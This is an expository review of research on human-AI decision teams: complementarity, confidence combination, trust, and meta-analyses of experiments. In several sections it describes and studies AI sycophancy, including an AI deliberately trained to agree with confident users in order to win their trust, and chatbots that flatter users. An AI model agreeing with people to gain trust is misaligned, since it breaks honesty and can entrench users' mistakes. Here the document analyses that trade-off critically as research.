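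In chess, the strongest move may lead to a position that a weaker player cannot play well. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes engines built for a tag-team version of the game, in which a coin toss before each move decides whether a team's strong or weak member plays. The weak members were copies of Maia, an engine that imitates human players of modest skill. The best of the new engines looked two moves ahead, accounted for who might make each move, and chose the option with the highest average chance of winning. With Maia as its partner, it scored 66.5% of the points against a team of Maia and Leela, a superhuman engine, although it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

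The new engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, giving away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance against Leela's 1.16. But its partner gave away only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner gave away 4.21. Some of this difference came from setting traps for the weak opponent, which has no equivalent in a clinic, and none of the partners were people. The benefit also depended on designing the engine for its particular partner. Engines designed for Maia lost when Hamade and colleagues paired them with an equally weak engine that played in a different style.

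### When contradiction costs trust

Amin and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument. Their simulated person, described earlier, always keeps an answer held with confidence above some threshold, and otherwise accepts the AI's answer with probability *r*. Unlike the rational user in Bansal and colleagues' training for teamwork, who compares expected scores, this person relies less on an AI that has contradicted their confident answers:

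*r* = 1 − *d*,

where *d* is the share of the confident cases on which the AI and the person disagree. It makes no difference to *r* which of them was right.

The team's error rate follows from this. Counting each type of error as a share of all cases, it is

person's errors when confident + AI's errors when the person is unsure + *d* × (person's errors when unsure − AI's errors when the person is unsure).

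The last term is the harm from lost trust. It grows as the AI gets better at the cases where the person is unsure, because ignoring good advice then does more harm.

For example, a radiologist reading 1,000 scans might be confident on 500 and right on 450 of those, but unsure on the other 500 and right on only 250. Two AIs are each right on 380 of the scans where the radiologist is unsure. On the scans where the radiologist is confident, the first AI is always right, while the second copies the radiologist's answers, including the 50 mistakes.

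| | AI that is right on all the confident cases | AI that copies the radiologist on them |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 880 | 830 |
| Disagreement on confident cases (*d*) | 10% | 0% |
| Reliance when unsure (*r*) | 90% | 100% |
| Team | 817 | 830 |

Under these assumptions, the copying AI makes the better team, even though it is 5 percentage points less accurate than the first AI. Its partner accepts all its advice on the difficult scans, while the first AI's partner rejects a tenth of its advice on them because of that AI's greater accuracy. The first AI would still outperform both teams if it worked alone.

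A developer would therefore like an AI that agrees with people when they are confident and corrects them when they are unsure. Amin and colleagues argue that a single model cannot do both well. They give the example of an invented admissions committee that is confident about applicants from privileged backgrounds and unsure about the rest. Test scores are the better guide to success for the privileged applicants, while school grades are better for the others. A simple model that gives scores and grades the same weights for every applicant has to suit one group or compromise between them.

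They also proved a general result for logistic regression, a standard model of this simple kind. Suppose a developer adjusts the model in small steps towards the version that agrees with the person most. Near that version, each step adds very little agreement but can still lose a substantial number of corrections. The number of corrections lost per unit of agreement gained therefore grows without limit, as long as the two goals still conflict.

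This is a limit on small models, like the earlier example of two groups and one straight line. A model that could identify an applicant's group could use different weights for each group. In the admissions simulation, the system that Amin and colleagues propose received each applicant's group, while the single models received only the grades and scores, so some of the system's advantage came from this extra information.

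### Two models and a switch

The proposed system contains one model trained to agree with the person and another trained to correct them. The agreeing model learns from the person's answers, with more weight on cases where the person is confident. The correcting model learns from the true answers, with more weight on cases where the person is unsure. If the developer doesn't know the person's threshold and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the weight is the person's confidence for the agreeing model and 1 minus that confidence for the correcting model. An image on which the person is 80% confident would have a weight of 0.8 in training the agreeing model and 0.2 in training the correcting one.

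In use, the person sees only the more confident model's answer to each case. This rule relies on each model being more confident on the kind of case that dominated its training, and it doesn't require measuring the person's confidence.

Amin and colleagues proved that this rule can come within a small margin, ε, of a perfect switch that always knows whether the person is confident. The proof assumes that the agreeing model is at least as confident as the other whenever the person is confident. It also assumes that when the rule wrongly chooses the agreeing model, that model is at most ε less likely to be right than the other. The proof therefore assumes most of what the rule has to achieve, so the experiment is better evidence that the rule works.

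A second theorem gives a minimum for the advantage of two models over one:

½ × κ × μ × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*².

Here *p* is the share of cases on which the person is confident, *D* is the distance between the two models' parameters, μ measures how quickly the loss rises as a model moves away from its best version, and κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy when confident. The advantage is largest when the two kinds of case are equally common and confident people are usually right. It disappears if confident people are right only half the time. However, the loss counts agreement with the person as a success in itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee more right answers.

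The experiment with everyday objects and dog breeds suits this design, because people usually recognise the objects with confidence and find the breeds harder. Amin and colleagues report that the two-model system raised team accuracy by up to 9% in relative terms (6.0 percentage points) over an AI trained for accuracy, and by 6% (4.2 points) over one trained on the team's result. The perfect switch did no better than the simple rule, with a team accuracy of 74.8% against 75.1%. With the agreeing model alone, the team was right on 60.7% of the images, less than the person achieved unaided.

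The people who received this advice were simulated. Amin and colleagues started from 4,644 human annotations of 500 images, used agreement between annotators as a measure of confidence, and trained a network to estimate confidence for the other images. They drew the threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8, and the formula for *r* determined how often the simulated person took advice. The experiment shows how well the system would work if people behaved this way, but it didn't test whether they do.

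The comparison also favours the two-model system because it had two networks, while each rival had one. An ordinary pair of accuracy-trained networks might have closed part of the gap, as might a single network if Amin and colleagues had not stopped its training early. The system alone was 7.5 points more accurate than its team with the simulated person, so it would be more useful as a replacement for that person than as an adviser.

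### Whether agreement earns trust

The formula for *r* implies a claim about psychology that researchers can test on people. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested it in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, using virtual advisers with human faces and voices. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a sixth of a second, said which contained more and how sure they were, then heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. Half of them learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong, and the other half never did.

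In one experiment with 46 participants, the advisers differed in how often they were right and how often they agreed with the participant. Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, but not to the more accurate ones. Participants with feedback valued accuracy most, although agreement still raised their trust.

A second experiment, with about 50 participants, is closer to Amin and colleagues' assumption. All three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, the first adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if they were unsure. The second had the opposite pattern, and the third agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the first adviser, who agreed more often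 when they were confident, though its lead over the second could have been due to chance. With feedback, they trusted the first adviser least and preferred the second, who agreed more often when they were unsure.

Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. Someone who feels certain of an answer and never learns whether it was right will conclude that an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong. This supports Amin and colleagues' formula in settings where people rarely find out who was right, as in much of radiology. Where people learn the right answer quickly, they can discover that an adviser who contradicts them is worth hearing, and an AI that agrees with confident people may then earn less trust. Neither result transfers directly to medical AI, because the dot task is far simpler than a diagnosis and the participants believed they were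 hearing a person's opinion, or at least a human voice.

### Agreement and sycophancy

An AI trained to repeat people's confident answers resembles a sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear. In Amin and colleagues' model, this does no direct harm, because confident people never change their answers and would keep their mistakes even if the AI disagreed.

If confident people can sometimes change their minds, an AI that agrees with them misses chances to correct their mistakes. In the example with 1,000 scans, the accurate AI contradicts the radiologist on 50 confident mistakes. If the radiologist rejects all 50 corrections, the accurate AI's team gets 13 fewer right answers than the copying AI's team, so the teams draw level if the radiologist accepts 13 of them, or 26%. Above that share, the copying AI's team does worse, because it loses more right answers to missed corrections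 than it gains from the radiologist's trust on the difficult scans. Those corrections may also be especially valuable, since a confident radiologist has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

The calculation assumes an AI that is always right when it contradicts a confident person. If the AI were right on only 80% of those 500 scans, with errors unrelated to the radiologist's, the two would disagree on 130 of them and the AI would be right on only 40. A radiologist who gave way to the AI at random would lose more right answers than they gained. Having the AI agree with confident people therefore sacrifices the least accuracy where their confidence is well founded and the AI is no more accurate than they are.

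Research on chatbots supports the idea that agreement increases trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants' confidence in a model's ability was 6–8% higher when it was sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI designed to be objective at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. These findings make Amin and colleagues' assumption more plausible, but also show the danger that an AI can gain this kind of trust without being more accurate.

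It is less clear whether trust earned by agreeing makes people more open to correction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions and asked which way they leaned before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings moved closer together after using it, and their accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version brought them together less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers found no evidence that flattery made critical information easier to accept.

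They think people expect some flattery and allow for it. If an AI always agreed with users' confident answers, they might likewise learn to ignore its agreement, and it would stop earning their trust. But the experiment is only an indirect test of Amin and colleagues' idea, since it measured how a conversation affected one decision, rather than the effect of an AI's record over many cases.

Agreement can also change how confident people are, which Amin and colleagues treat as fixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an AI that shows users only examples that fit their hypothesis can make them certain when they should be doubtful, because they never see the conflicting evidence. Suppose the copying AI's support made the radiologist confident on 100 of the scans that used to seem difficult, but no more accurate on them. The radiologist would get 50 of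 these right instead of the 76 that following the AI's advice would have given, and the team's total would fall from 830 right answers to 804, which is lower than the total for the team with the AI that contradicts the radiologist.

Amin and colleagues recognise that an agreeing AI can reinforce bad decisions, as their own results for the agreeing model show. They therefore limit agreement to cases where the person would not have listened to a correction, and use the trust this builds to correct people elsewhere. An AI that insists on correcting confident people may achieve nothing in those cases and lose its influence in others. This defence is reasonable if confident people won't change their minds, but the agreeing model still learns from their mistakes as if they were right answers.

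An AI might keep the benefit without endorsing errors by giving no advice when the person is confident. It would then never contradict them in those cases, so the formula for *r* implies that they would rely on it as much as on an AI that always agreed. The switching rule could withhold the answer whenever the agreeing model was the more confident of the two. A trial with real users would have to test whether people trust an AI that is often silent as much as one that often agrees.

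## Whether anything can tell which party is right when they disagree

As the comparison of models A and B showed, an AI that errs on different cases from the person helps only if the team settles the resulting disagreements well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states that a rule for sending some cases to the person and the rest to the AI improves on the AI alone only if it sends the person more cases that only the person gets right than cases that only the AI gets right. The value of training for complementary errors therefore depends on whether anything known at the time of the decision can distinguish these two kinds of case. The candidates are each party's stated confidence, the type of case, and the record of past disagreements.

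### What two confidence ratings can guarantee

Peng and colleagues proved that averaging two parties' probabilities, or following whichever party is surer, can be less accurate than either party alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. In their setting, each party reports a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a fixed rule turns the two reports into an answer. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. Their theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other one is completely certain.

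The construction in the proof produces small examples. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each report the probability of a malignant tumour for each of 34 scans.

| Number of scans | Radiologist's report | AI's report | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | Benign |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | Benign |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Malignant |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Malignant |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Malignant |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Malignant |

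Both parties are calibrated. Each reports a 40% chance of malignancy on 5 scans, of which 2 are malignant, and an 80% chance on 15 scans, of which 12 are malignant, and each is always right when certain. Working alone, each gets 29 scans right. But the average of 40% and 80% is 60%, so a team that averages the reports calls the six benign tumours malignant and gets only 28 right. Following the more confident party gives the same result, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is.

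On these scans, the team should answer "benign" whenever the reports are 40% and 80%, which would get all 34 right. But that rule can fail on other scans, such as a hypothetical set of 22. On 8 of them the reports are again 40% and 80%, but the tumours are all malignant. On the other 14 the tumours are benign, and one party is certain of this while the other reports 40% (12 scans) or 80% (2 scans). Both parties are again calibrated, and each gets 17 right alone, but the rule gets only 14 right. The team could not have told from the reports alone whether 40% and 80% went with a benign tumour, as in the first set, or a malignant one.

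The general proof works the same way. Suppose a rule doesn't always follow the radiologist and doesn't always follow the AI. Then it overrules the radiologist on some pair of reports and overrules the AI on some pair. For each such pair, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases on which overruling that party is a mistake. On that set, the rule is less accurate than the party it overruled and no more accurate than the other. On the two sets combined, the rule is therefore less accurate than both parties.

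Certainty is an exception because no further information can change it, but 95% confidence is not enough. Suppose a radiologist is 95% confident that each of 100 scans is malignant, and 5 turn out to be benign. If the AI disagrees on exactly those 5, the radiologist is wrong every time they disagree. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes.

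The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. It also applies only when the team is scored by the number of right answers. If the team is scored by the squared error of its probabilities, averaging can never do worse than the less accurate party, as the ambiguity decomposition shows. Finally, the theorem covers only rules that use just the two reports, so it doesn't apply to a radiologist who looks at the scan again after a disagreement.

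### Independence and joint data

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining judgments comes with guarantees: independence, which Condorcet's jury theorem assumes, and joint data. Records of the 34 scans would show that the tumour was always benign when the reports were 40% and 80%, and a rule fitted to those records would use this. Independence is no more certain here than it was for juries, which leaves joint data. Joint training and post hoc combination both depend on joint data, so the theorem doesn't favour either.

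Treating overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect, can make a shared judgment seem much more likely to be right than it is. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83% if the two judge independently. But if the AI has only reprocessed the doctor's evidence and flags exactly the same patients, the probability stays at 6.5%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlation neglect can make a person less accurate with informative advice than without any. In the paper's model, this happens when the AI is weak and the person already knows a moderate share of its information.

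In an intermediate case, a team knows how the AI's answers relate to the person's but not how they relate to the truth. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can't run them all. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when the scientist can still be sure of benefiting. Their method takes the part of the AI's estimate that the person's estimate doesn't predict and adds a small multiple of it to the person's estimate. The result is guaranteed to have a lower squared error than the person's estimate alone if the AI's answers rise with the truth by at least some known amount and its errors are unrelated to the person's or negatively correlated with them.

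If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error).

Here δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors. If half the variance in the person's estimates is error, γ must be less than half of δ for the guarantee to hold. For a very accurate person, almost any positive correlation between the errors rules out the guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker than complementarity, since it ensures that the team will beat the person but not that it will beat the AI.

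Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's. It was 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for forecasts from ForecastBench, a test built from prediction markets and other data. The second figure may be unreliable, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice what forecasting 50% every time would give on yes-or-no questions. They also tried prompts that told the model to correct likely human errors, to argue against the obvious view or to rely on different information. Only the prompt to argue against the obvious view made the correlation negative, changing it to −0.34 on the social science experiments. The model's squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, while the combined error fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049, so the less accurate AI was a very slightly better partner. Byun and Wilder conclude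 that developers will probably have to train models to make complementary errors, because prompting alone is unreliable.

### Counting the overrides

Campagner and colleagues take a different approach, and ask what must have happened for a team to beat both its members. They follow each case from the person's first answer, through the AI's answer, to the final decision. If the team never overrules an answer on which both parties agree, its lead over the AI is

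(cases where it rightly kept the person's answer) − (cases where it wrongly kept the person's answer),

counting only disagreements. Its lead over the person is the same difference for the cases where it adopted the AI's answer. The team therefore beats both members exactly when the overrides in each direction fix more errors than they cause. If the team sometimes does overrule agreed answers, each lead grows by the number of shared errors it corrects and shrinks by the number of shared right answers it abandons.

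They applied these conditions to seven data sets in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI's output. One is from the knee study described earlier, and another, on colorectal endoscopy, contrasts with it.

| | Colorectal endoscopy | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer, rightly / wrongly | 954 / 251 | 202 / 238 |
| Switched to the AI's answer, rightly / wrongly | 827 / 540 | 46 / 21 |
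| Overruled an agreed answer, rightly / wrongly | 245 / 173 | 1 / 11 |
| Accuracy of person / AI / team | 77% / 73% / 80% | 76% / 80% / 77% |

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool. They settled 69% of their 2,572 disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with the 58% needed to match their unaided accuracy. When they kept their own answer, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong. When they switched to the AI's, they were right about 1.5 times as often as they were wrong. They adopted the AI's answer in 77% of the disagreements in which it was right and 36% of those in which it was wrong, so they had some ability, though imperfect, to tell which party was right. The counts don't show which cues they used.

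These endoscopists also changed 418 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, and most of the changes were corrections. These changes account for 72 of the 359 right answers the team gained over the unaided endoscopists. Endoscopists could make such corrections without any AI by looking at a video a second time, so part of the team's advantage may have come from another chance to answer.

The knee radiologists met only one of the two conditions. Switching to the AI's answer helped them slightly, but when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were wrong more often than right, so the team did worse than the AI alone.

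Three of the seven teams beat both of their members. In those three, the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI had been more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee data don't fit that explanation well, because those radiologists mostly kept their own answers. How often each party was right when they disagreed may explain more. The radiologists kept their answer in 91% of the disagreements in which they were right and 84% of those in which the AI was right, so they had some ability to tell who was right. But the AI was right in 284 disagreements and they were right in only 223. If those two numbers were swapped, the same rates would give about 257 right decisions to keep their answer and 187 wrong ones, and 36 right switches and 27 wrong ones,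 which satisfies both conditions. Because a more accurate AI is right more often when the two disagree, the person working with it needs better judgment about when to overrule it.

Some of the data sets are also hard to interpret. The knee study had 12 radiologists and 120 cases, which should give 1,440 judgments, but the published counts add up to 1,548. The counts in several other data sets don't match the studies' descriptions either. The colorectal counts add up to 10,580, only 4 fewer than expected, so that study is stronger evidence. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies.

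*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a team succeeds only if it beats the oracle ceiling. A rule that picks one of the two answers can never do this. The colorectal team, at 80% against a ceiling of 87%, would fail too. This standard suits testing whether a discussion produces new answers, but it would count a rule that chooses almost perfectly between the two existing answers as a failure.

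### A weaker partner with different errors

The conditions of Campagner and colleagues can be checked only after the truth is known. Steyvers and colleagues model what a team can achieve if it knows in advance how accurate the parties are and how their confidence is correlated. Suppose each party's strength measures how clearly its internal scores separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in those scores. If the noise is the same for both, the best combination of two parties with strengths *h* and *m* and correlation *r* has a squared strength of

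(*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*) ÷ (1 − *r*²).

If a person has a strength of 1, adding a second, equally strong person whose correlation with the first is 0.7 raises the squared strength to 1.18. Adding a classifier with a strength of only 0.8 but a correlation of 0.4 with the first person raises it to 1.19. The weaker partner is slightly more useful, and the same would be true if both candidates were AIs. But if the classifier's strength were 0.4, the classifier would add nothing, because the formula would give exactly 1.

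This agrees with what Steyvers and colleagues found when 145 people and five image classifiers labelled distorted photographs. A person paired with a classifier could beat both pairs of people and pairs of classifiers, even when one partner was less accurate, but only if the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range. The benchmark was those other pairs rather than each partner alone, so these results don't establish complementarity in the usual sense.

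The experiment also measured how much confidence ratings help to settle disagreements. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the labels of a person and a classifier gave an accuracy of 63.6%. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, while adding the classifier's raised it to 70.7%. Using both, along with a model of which labels each party tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%. On the least distorted photographs, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%. Confidence therefore helped to identify which party was right, though it offers no guarantee in general, and the combining rule had learned from joint data how to interpret it.

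*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar result for people advised by AIs that were all 66% accurate. The AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each increase of 0.1 on this scale raised the team's average margin over its better member by about 2 percentage points. A developer may therefore be able to improve a team without changing the AI's answers.

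Another option is to have a second person break the tie when a person and a machine disagree, as in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). This works best when people's decisions are less correlated with the machine's than with each other's. When both correlations are high and the machine is more accurate than the people, this method beats a majority vote of people but does worse than the machine alone.

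### Types of case on which one party is better

A team may not need to judge each disagreement separately if it knows which party is better at which type of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. They prove that complementarity is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type. It is also impossible if the team gives the person the same weight on every type, however different the parties' errors are.

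In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. The team gives the doctor a weight of 25% on type 1 and 75% on type 2.

| Average error in grades | Type 1: doctor / AI | Type 2: doctor / AI | Team overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate differences in skill | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.53 |
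| Large differences in skill | 1.15 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Both parties worse on type 1 | 1.48 / 0.53 | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |

The overall accuracy of each party and the weights are the same in every row, but the team beats the AI's 0.5 only in the last two. Donahue and colleagues give the general condition. Let *w* be the weight on the person for each type of case, and let *D* be the AI's error minus the person's. The team beats an AI that is more accurate overall than the person when

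covariance of *w* and *D* > (person's average error − AI's average error) × average *w*.

With large differences in skill, the covariance is 0.175 and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the team beats the AI by 0.05 grades. With moderate differences, the covariance is only 0.1, so the team does worse than the AI by 0.025 grades. If the doctor also relied on the wrong party, with a weight of 90% on type 1 and 10% on type 2, the team's error would be 0.79, worse than either party alone.

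This supports training an AI on the team's result. Such training can increase the covariance by making the AI much better on some types of case and worse on others, as long as the team can recognise the types and adjust how much it relies on the AI. If the AI's extra errors fall on scans that look like all the others, *w* cannot vary with *D* and the team gains nothing from those errors.

However, Donahue and colleagues proved that a team that achieves complementarity cannot do better than the unaided person on every type of case. With large differences in skill, for instance, the doctor's average error on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46 grades when the AI is involved. If the types correspond to age groups or ethnic groups, one group receives worse diagnoses while the average improves.

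### Whether high error correlation rules out a gain

In the last row of the example, both parties find type 1 harder, yet the team still gains because the doctor is almost always right on type 2. This conflicts with a simple test that Guo and colleagues, whose definition of error correlation appears earlier, propose for deciding whether a team is worthwhile. They state that a team using answers and confidence ratings can beat both members if and only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. For two parties with the same accuracy *a*, their equation for this threshold reduces to

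*a*² ÷ (1 − *a*).

At 80% accuracy the equation gives a correlation of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1, and the paper's text gives 0.8 for the same case. The equation passes 1 at an accuracy of about 62%, and above that it would rule nothing out. A footnote restricts it to parties who do little better than chance, which excludes most teams worth using. According to the paper, higher accuracy makes complementarity harder to achieve, but the equation's value and the simpler threshold, *a*, both rise with accuracy.

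Guo and colleagues report that pairs below their threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. This fits the finding that teams gain more when their members' errors overlap less, but it doesn't establish a point beyond which gains are impossible.

For two equally accurate parties with error rate *e*, the opportunity is

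*e* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − correlation).

At 90% accuracy, that is 5.4% of cases if the correlation is 0.4 and 0.5% if it is 0.94. A high correlation therefore makes the possible gain small, but only a correlation of exactly 1 removes it.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, and 95 of each one's 100 errors are on the same scans. The correlation between their errors is 0.94, above even the simpler threshold of 0.9. Suppose also that 20 of the scans show metal clips from earlier surgery. The radiologist recognises these scans and always reads them correctly, while the AI gets 5 of them wrong. If the radiologist decides those 20 scans and the AI decides the rest, the team gets 905 right, more than either alone. A rule based on confidence could do the same if the radiologist reported complete certainty on those scans and no others, which is the exception that Peng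 and colleagues' theorem allows.

In the same example, a specialised AI could be less accurate on scans with clips without making the team less accurate. If training made it wrong on all 20 of those scans but corrected 10 of its other errors, the AI alone would fall from 900 right answers to 895, while the team would rise from 905 to 915. If the 15 extra errors were instead scattered among ordinary scans, where they couldn't be recognised, the team would fall to 900.

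## What happened when people and AI decided together

Formulas can show a team's potential gain, but measuring its actual gain takes experiments with people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, chosen from 5,126 search results because they had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

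### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a human-AI team with the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two did better. Two hypothetical experiments show how much the result can depend on this choice.

| | Person | AI | Team | Team minus person | Team minus AI | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 60% | 80% | 75% | +15 | −5 | −5 |
| Second experiment | 80% | 60% | 78% | −2 | +18 | −2 |
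| Average | 70% | 70% | 76.5% | +6.5 | +6.5 | −3.5 |

On average, these teams beat the person and the AI by 6.5 points each. Yet in both experiments, one member would have done better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern in real experiments. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation of the individual scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

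| Team compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse member | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The average team did far better than its weaker member but slightly worse than its stronger one, so it did not show complementarity, which requires beating the stronger member. Its lead over the AI could be due to chance. The test for complementarity is slightly too strict, because researchers pick the stronger member using the same scores they compare with the team's, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two scores. The average also poorly predicts how any particular team will do, since sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation among the results.

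### Which member was stronger

How well a person and an AI did together depended largely on which was better alone. In the 121 results where the person was better than the AI, teams beat the person by 0.46 on average. In the 249 where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54, although they still beat the person by 0.74.

Results of the second kind are easy to mistake for successes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) re-examined eight studies that had credited an AI's explanations with improving people's decisions. In all eight, the AI would have done better without the person. Four of these studies follow.

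| Task | Person | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting people's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting dangerously low blood oxygen (AUROC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

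A rough calculation, which assumes the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's, supports this explanation. The team judging hotel reviews settled about 60% of its disagreements correctly and needed 69% to match the AI. The team judging birds settled about 86% correctly and needed only 61% to match the person. So the bird team could match its better member with a lower success rate, but it also judged better. Some participants had read descriptions of how the AI behaved on different kinds of case, which raised team accuracy on some tasks, though on one of them the team still did worse than the AI alone.

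The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose among options or give a number, teams fell short of their better member by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams beat their better member by 0.19. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work has many routine parts the AI can fill in, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between the two answers.

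In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Those teams beat their better member by 0.22 on average, which could again be chance. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about advice but very weak evidence about deferral.

### Newer experiments and the role of feedback

Most of the AIs in those experiments were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

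The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the person was helping the AI or holding it back. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams have become worse, since the experiments differ and the confidence intervals overlap. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody has noticed.

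Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI did better than other teams, whether measured against the person alone or against the better of the two alone. This fits the argument for giving each the tasks it is good at, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 original papers and reached a more hopeful interpretation. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn where the AI tends to fail. In the only 10 studies that gave such feedback, human–AI teams beat their better member by 0.12 on average, while teams without feedback fell short by 0.17.

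Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The evidence is stronger among experiments in which the AI explained its answers. In those, teams with feedback were 0.30 ahead of the better member, and teams without it were 0.31 behind. Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps only if people can find out whether it was good. But just 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have used easier tasks or better-matched partners.

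### Explanations and overlapping errors

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments under conditions that favoured teamwork. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as a person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. In the review tasks they earned a bonus only if their accuracy passed 90%, which they could not achieve by always following the AI.

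Under these conditions, every team was more accurate than either of its members alone. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. The same help raised accuracy by a relative 20% on the logic questions but only 2% on the book reviews.

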